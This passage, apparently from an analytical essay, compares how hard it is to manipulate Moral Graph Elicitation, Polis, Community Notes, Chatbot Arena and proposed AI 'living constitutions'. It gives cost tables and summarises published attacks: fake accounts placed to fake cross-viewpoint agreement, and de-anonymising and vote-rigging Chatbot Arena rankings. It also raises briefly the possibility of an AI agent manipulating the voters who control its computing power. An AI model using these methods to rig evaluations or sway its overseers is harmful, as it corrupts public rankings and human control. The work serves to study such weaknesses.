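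Syed and colleagues found that, under flooding, a random selection of arguments covered more reasons than the ranked list. With a 25% coalition, the scores were 0.44 and 0.37. This supports the earlier suggestion to draw one of each participant's three stories by lottery. But the random lists left out far more of the arguments that other voters had cited.

The voters in these simulations are software with fixed habits, and the arguments they read don't change their votes. The results therefore show how a coalition affects the list, but not how it affects the outcome of the poll. Both studies also assume that the organiser has verified everyone, so no member can vote twice or use a fake account, and a coalition of 25% consists of 250 separate people. On an open website, one person with 250 accounts could do the same damage.

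### Trusting voters instead of values

An organiser who can't check everyone's passport could let trust spread from people they have already verified. Tournesol, a website where users compare YouTube videos to decide which should be recommended more widely, has done this since 2023. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian et al., 2024) describes how the site's scoring works.

Tournesol first assigns trust to users whose email addresses come from organisations that don't hand them out freely, such as the World Health Organization. These users can vouch for others, who receive part of their trust and can pass some of it on. The method is close to PageRank with trusted starting points, except that no one's trust can exceed 1.

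Hoang and colleagues prove that, under Tournesol's settings, one person's vouches can add at most four times that person's own trust to the system. If someone with full trust vouched for a thousand fake accounts, the accounts would gain at most 4 points of trust in total. Using this method to choose voters would avoid the worst problem with trusted values, because the organiser decides who is probably a real person and leaves the moral judgements to the voters.

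Tournesol also gives untrusted people some voting weight, capped for each video at a total of 2 votes plus a tenth of the trusted voting weight. If wisdom votes worked this way, the cap on a link with 15 fully trusted voters would be 3.5 votes. No number of fake accounts could then supply the seven votes needed to end the majority in the earlier example, though 3.5 votes could still trigger a strict veto. On a pair of invented cards that no trusted person had seen, the accounts would have 2 votes between them, too few to create a link that needs five.

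The protection would also reduce the weight of votes from people who have nobody to vouch for them. Tournesol halves the weight of ratings that users give privately, because outsiders can't check them, and many participants in the abortion scenario would want to vote in private. A real movement would lose very little influence. Its members could vouch for one another, starting from a few who have an accepted email address, and the nine people who plant three invented cards could all be using their real identities.

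## Is the process harder to manipulate than voting?

A movement whose members all use their real identities can also swing an ordinary vote, so MGE's weaknesses count against it only where voting does better. Theory doesn't settle which is harder to manipulate. In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that almost every way of making a group decision sometimes rewards people for acting strategically, and his proof covers interviews as well as ballots.

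### What Gibbard's theorem covers

Gibbard considered any process in which each participant does something, such as ticking a box, ranking candidates or talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes, and a fixed rule turns these actions into one outcome. Participants can ignore strategy if each of them has a course of action that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that if a rule can produce three or more outcomes, and everyone has such a course of action whatever their preferences, then one participant must be a dictator who can bring about any of those outcomes alone.

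In MGE, a participant answers interview questions, approves a card and casts wisdom votes. The outcome is the value that wins in a given context, and the trial's graph had 85 values. No participant is a dictator, so there must be situations in which a participant's best answers depend on what others do.

A mother might read the story about moving from discipline to curiosity and sincerely think that the narrator became wiser, but not want a chatbot to encourage her own ten-year-old to follow his curiosity. She does better by answering no if the vote on that link is close, and otherwise loses nothing by telling the truth.

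In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that MGE may get past some of the impasses of social choice theory, the study of group decisions, because it also collects information about how values fit together. They quote the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the field needed a broader base of information. That is a good answer to Arrow's theorem, an older result about the difficulty of combining people's rankings, because Arrow assumed that people submit only rankings. But Gibbard's theorem allows people to submit anything, so it still applies when they give richer answers.

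Some simple procedures give nobody a reason to lie. A majority vote between two options is one, because there are only two outcomes. Another is to ask how strict ChatGPT should be with the boy, on a scale from 0 to 10, and take the middle answer. Someone who wants an 8 when the middle answer is 5 gains nothing by claiming to want a 10. This works if everyone likes an outcome less the further it is from their favourite, whereas Gibbard's theorem allows for any preferences.

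MGE isn't strictly deterministic either, because a language model may word a card differently from one run to the next. But randomness gives only limited protection against manipulation. In 1977 Gibbard showed that the only random procedures that never reward strategy are lotteries over very simple rules. For example, a procedure can draw a participant's name and adopt that person's favourite, or draw two options and hold a majority vote between them.

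The theorem does not establish how often acting strategically helps or how hard it is to do well. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a question and 40% no. In a vote of about 500 people, a single ballot has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. On a link with 15 voters, the chance is about one in six. A participant in MGE therefore has far more reason to think about strategy, although changing a single link may not change which value wins.

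MGE is harder to manipulate than a simple vote, where an attacker knows exactly which ballot to cast. An attacker in MGE has to guess how the interviewer will word a card and which cards the model will pair. That should deter casual attempts, but the team published its code, so a serious attacker could rehearse privately as often as they liked.

### What would each attack cost?

Suppose 500 people vote on a question and split 275 to 225. A coalition needs 51 extra votes to overturn the result, or 51 minutes of work if each vote takes a minute. In the moral graph, 12 coordinated votes could reverse a typical link and seven could remove it, if the organiser requires only a majority. Twelve interviews of 15 minutes take three hours. By this measure, overturning the vote takes more people but less work than reversing the link.

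But this compares a close vote with a lopsided link, which 11 of 15 voters supported and only two opposed. If 500 people split in the same proportions, about 367 to 67, a coalition would need 301 votes, or five hours of work.

| | Overturn a 275–225 vote | Overturn a 367–67 vote | Reverse one link | Remove one link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition members | 51 | 301 | 12 | 7 |
| Total time | 51 minutes | 5 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |
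| Wages at $12 an hour | $10.20 | $60.20 | $36 | $21 |
| Wages plus $3 per account | $163.20 | $963.20 | $72 | $42 |

The $3 is an estimate from *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) of the monthly cost of maintaining an account with a verified phone number on the social network X. If accounts are free, the close vote is the cheapest target. Once an account costs more than about 66 cents, reversing the link is cheaper. When opinion splits the same way in the vote and on the link, the link is cheaper in every row. Bots would cut wages to almost nothing, so accounts would be nearly the whole cost, and attacking the link takes fewer accounts.

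An attacker gains more by overturning a vote than by reversing a link, because the vote settles the decision and the link is one of 100. But in the small graph used earlier to explain PageRank, nine people could put their chosen value in first place, which would cost $54 including accounts. In an ordinary vote, though, the same 51 people can usually answer every question on the ballot, so they might change several close results at once.

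The organiser's budget matters as well. Interviewing 500 people costs $1,500 in wages. The same money would pay for 7,500 one-minute votes. With a 10% margin, a coalition would then need 751 votes, and its costs, including accounts, would rise to about $2,400. An organiser who cares only about resisting coalitions should therefore spend the money on more voters. MGE uses the longer interviews to record what people care about and why, which a one-minute vote can't do.

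All of these figures apply when the organiser recruits people the same way for both methods. Random invitations would make every attack much harder.

### Did the MGE team's comparison with Polis test resistance?

Klingefjord and colleagues ran a rival method in their two Polis studies of 300 people each. One repeated Anthropic's exercise in writing rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion scenario.

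Afterwards, participants answered survey questions on a five-point scale, such as whether they trusted the process and felt that their contributions expressed what they cared about. The team counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. MGE's higher scores are evidence that participants saw it as more legitimate, but not that it resists manipulation, because nobody tried to manipulate either process.

Participants can feel that a process is fair while a coalition is steering it. To compare how well the two processes resist manipulation, the team would have had to put the same secret coalition into both, perhaps 15 people in every 300, and count how many results changed.

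Researchers could still do a simpler version with the published data by adding invented voters to the records from both methods and rerunning the software that identifies the winners. This would miss anything that depends on timing, such as stories the model writes only after a coalition's card arrives, but it would put both methods through the same test for the first time.

### How does Polis handle coordinated groups?

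Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, then highlights the statements that people in different groups support. If a hundred members of a campaign join and vote alike, they should end up in one group. Their votes would make that group larger without making the other groups agree with them.

The developers are relaxed about such campaigns. In The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis*, they write that many ways of cheating would be "trivial to detect" in the data, and they avoid giving details that might help attackers. They don't consider a mass turnout from one camp cheating, and they value it because organisers may know less about that camp than they think.

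The claim about detection is plausible. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. In the median conversation, people cast an average of 32.5 votes. With three possible answers per statement, 32 votes allow nearly two quadrillion different records, so a block of identical records would stand out. MGE's three votes allow only 27 different records with the answers yes, no and not sure, or 64 with the four answers in the institute's account. The median conversation also had an average of about 79 votes per statement, compared with at most 15 for each link in the moral graph.

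Fake accounts are a bigger problem. By default, Polis recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies may count as a new participant. *What we think about Polis* warns that one person could use several devices or virtual private networks to vote many times, and that this keeps Polis from growing beyond trusted communities. Organisers can ask people to log in. Gelauff excluded two conversations from the analysis because of concerns about vote integrity.

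A small group could also affect which statements other people see. Polis draws statements at random, but gives some a higher chance than others. If a statement has received S responses, of which A are "agree" and P are "pass", its priority is

priority = [(1 − p)(E + 1) a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

where p = (P + 1)/(S + 2), a = (A + 1)/(S + 2), and E measures how strongly the statement divides the groups. If the first five people all pass, p is 6/7 and a is 1/7. If they all agree, the two values swap. With E held constant, five early passes leave the statement with a priority 1,296 times lower than five early agreements would.

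So five people who arrive early could make a new statement very hard to find, without writing anything or disagreeing with anyone. Gelauff notes that early passes can do this in honest conversations, but didn't study it as an attack. The formula didn't apply between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug gave every statement an equal chance.

Coalition members can't choose which statement they see next, whereas in MGE they can in effect choose a card by describing it. How much protection this gives depends on the organiser. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements where organisers offered a short list, but on 15% where the list kept growing. With a growing list, coalition members who wanted to reach one statement might have to vote on many others first.

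Polis organisers have as much influence as MGE organisers. In the median conversation, they had written 23 statements before anyone else voted. Across 112 conversations, they rejected about 45% of participants' statements, and Polis didn't tell participants whether theirs had been accepted. The rejections may have been innocent. Rejected statements had drawn more passes than comparable ones but not significantly more disagreement, which we would expect if organisers were removing confusing statements.

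An outsider would struggle to audit the groups because the software updates them continuously from their previous state and doesn't save the earlier steps. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, the result differed from the reported number in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily wrong, so an auditor couldn't use the difference as evidence of manipulation.

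### Can a coalition fake agreement between opponents?

The best test of manipulation comes from Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, which has been open to users worldwide since 2022. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The software is meant to show a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. It models each rating as

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

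Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, f_u is the rater's position on a single scale of viewpoints (usually close to a left–right scale), and f_n is the note's slant on the same scale. If only one camp likes a note, the product f_u × f_n accounts for that camp's ratings. The remainder, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, and X shows the note if the score is above 0.40.

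Selvam and colleagues looked for a way to fake this agreement. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, the company behind X, and the study used X's published data, not the live system. The attack relies on how the software places each rater on the scale, which is according to their past ratings. An attacker can choose a position for each fake account and rate old notes to match.

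To do this, the attacker has to predict how the software will score a note. The researchers trained a small model to estimate this from the note's text, for about $20 or less. They then simulated 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 existing notes, aiming for positions spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The accounts ended up between −0.4 and 0.4, which covers much of the range of real users. If such accounts all rate a new note as helpful, the software counts this as agreement between opponents.

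Among recent notes with below-median scores, 7.0% would have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten such ratings, or 10.7% if the accounts could also reach the extremes of the scale. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was between 27% and 32%. But no note with a score below −0.05 could have crossed with so few ratings. Ten accounts and ten ratings would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for the accounts.

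They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. With the raters' positions fixed, the software in effect plots the ratings against those positions, fits a straight line, and uses the line's height at the centre as the score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note is moderately to the left and likes it. If someone on the far left then rates it unhelpful, the line tilts upwards towards the right, which raises its height at the centre. An auditor looking for people who supported the note would miss this attacker.

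X has several other safeguards, which the simulation didn't include. X looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. This attack can easily get past only the last of these. After the study, X also began comparing a note's overall score with its score among contributors X had asked to rate notes, and it doesn't show the note if the two differ too much. When X asks a random 1% of contributors, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000.

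Blocking a note may be easier than promoting one. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters worked together to mark down helpful notes with one slant, the algorithm showed none of the notes they targeted. Helpful notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. In simulations where raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, 5% could sometimes be enough.

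Uncoordinated attackers did even more damage. When about 12% of raters marked down every note they thought deserved to appear, the algorithm stopped showing any helpful notes. It normally ignores raters who often disagree with its final decisions, but this many attackers changed those decisions, so their ratings no longer looked unusual. A targeted attack is easier to spot, because the share of notes shown on one side falls from about 20% to 1%.

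Truong and colleagues modelled only the core algorithm and this one filter, so the real system may perform better. Their simulated raters also followed the algorithm's assumptions, which should have improved its results. Even without attackers, the algorithm failed to show 30–40% of the helpful notes under the most favourable conditions.

Hoang and colleagues, who build the video-rating site Tournesol, cite an argument that disinformation groups have already infiltrated Community Notes and coordinated their ratings.

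The same method would be difficult to add to the moral graph. X can place raters on a scale because it has a long record of their ratings, and a fake account needs time to build such a record. MGE collects one interview and three votes per person, so it would have to rely on self-reported party, which people can misstate.

### What happens when votes feed a ranking?

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into a public ranking, and AI companies have a reason to rig it because a high position is valuable advertising. As with the moral graph, each vote compares a pair, and software combines the votes into one list.

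Chatbot Arena hides the models' names so that fans can't vote for their favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that simple software could usually tell which model had written an answer. On well-chosen questions, its accuracy was over 95%. They then simulated an attacker who always voted for one model.

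Moving a model from second place to first took 696 votes, about 3.5% of the number it already had. Moving another from fifth to first took 3,127. But the site chooses the pairs at random, so the attacker would have to ask about 45,000 questions to cast the 696 votes and 206,000 to cast the 3,127, or about 65 questions per vote. MGE's software doesn't choose stories at random, and it shows participants both cards, so a coalition doesn't need to work out which value it is voting on.

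In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed how an attacker can avoid much of that work. The ranking method, Bradley–Terry, calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models also slightly changes the target's score. An attacker can therefore use every comparison by voting for whichever answer helps the target most. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. One small model rose one place after 27,000 ordinary votes, compared with 15 places with rigging.

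PageRank has a similar property, so someone who wants a value to win can help it by voting on a pair that doesn't include it. Each vote therefore carries more information, which is useful when voters are sincere, but attackers also have more pairs where their votes can help the value they favor.

Both teams worked offline and told Chatbot Arena's operators about the weakness before publishing. When Huang and colleagues wrote their paper, the operators knew of no real attempts to rig the ranking. They were already limiting how often people could vote and trying to detect bots, and they were adding logins.

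### Could a process survive a majority of bad actors?

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher tolerance for attackers than any of these studies. It proposes that citizens and developers keep revising a written set of principles for a national AI model. Citizens suggest provisions or mark existing ones as contested, and a committee decides. In a computer simulation, the process held up when 55% of the citizens were bad actors under one attack, 80% under another and 65% under a mixture of attacks.

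The simulation had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. In the capture attack, bad actors proposed harmful provisions. In the dilution attack, they swamped the committee by contesting everything they reviewed. Each provision was either harmful or harmless. Honest committee members judged this correctly 85% of the time, while bad members voted for harmful provisions 95% of the time. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. The three figures are the highest shares of bad actors at which at least 95% of runs passed.

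The result depends heavily on who sits on the committee. Developers held half the seats, and Beltoft and colleagues assumed that all of them were honest. On the voting figures above, a harmful provision should typically win a majority once about 44% of the committee are bad actors. Reaching that share would take about 88% of citizens being bad actors with half the seats reserved for honest developers, but only 44% with none reserved. By chance, some committees have more bad actors than others, so runs begin to fail well before 88%.

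Beltoft and colleagues tested this by changing the number of seats reserved for developers. When at least three quarters of citizens were bad actors, under the mixed attack, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% if developers held three quarters of the seats, 58% if they held half, and zero if they held a quarter. So the protection came mainly from the developers, whom the simulation never allowed to cheat. In MGE, however, the organiser is one of the people who could manipulate the result.

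The 80% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a constitution can pass this test while leaving out most of what honest citizens proposed. Under the dilution attack, only 40% of harmless proposals entered the constitution, averaged over all shares of bad actors. The committee could review 20 items a round, and its backlog reached an average of 2,737. Even with no bad actors, the backlog was 465, so letting the committee review more items might change the result considerably.

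The simulation assumed that every citizen was a separate person. Other proposals for public control of AI do the same. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, want the public to decide how much computing power a deployed AI agent receives. People would contribute a special currency for or against the agent, and each side's support would be

support = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

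In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters who give 4 units each have a combined support of 100, while one opponent who gives 36 has a support of 36. This rewards broad support over wealth. But if the opponent could pose as nine people giving 4 each, their support would rise to 324. Because the formula makes fake accounts more valuable, it depends on strict identity checks, which Chandra and colleagues assume are in place. They leave open how to stop the AI agent itself from manipulating the people who vote on it.

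### Which attacks has anyone tried?

In the table below, "tested" means researchers staged or simulated an attack by that route, or measured its effect. "Argued" means the evidence is a proof, arithmetic, observation or a comparison with other settings. "Unknown" means none of these studies examined that route. A test can show weakness as well as strength, and most tests were simulations.

Two experiments described earlier count as tests of a simple vote because they used ordinary opinion questions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much AI-written messages changed people's answers, and Westwood's survey program changed the voting intention it reported when instructed to. MGE is the only method here with an AI interviewer, which gives an attacker one more part of the process to target.

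| Method | Campaigns | Insincere participants | Fake accounts | Coordinated votes | AI interviewer | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | Tested | Argued | Tested | Argued | None | Argued |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Polis | Unknown | Argued | Argued | Argued | None | Argued |
| Community Notes | Unknown | Tested | Tested | Tested | None | Unknown |
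| Chatbot Arena | Unknown | Tested | Argued | Tested | None | Unknown |
| Living constitution | Unknown | Tested | Unknown | Tested | None | Unknown |
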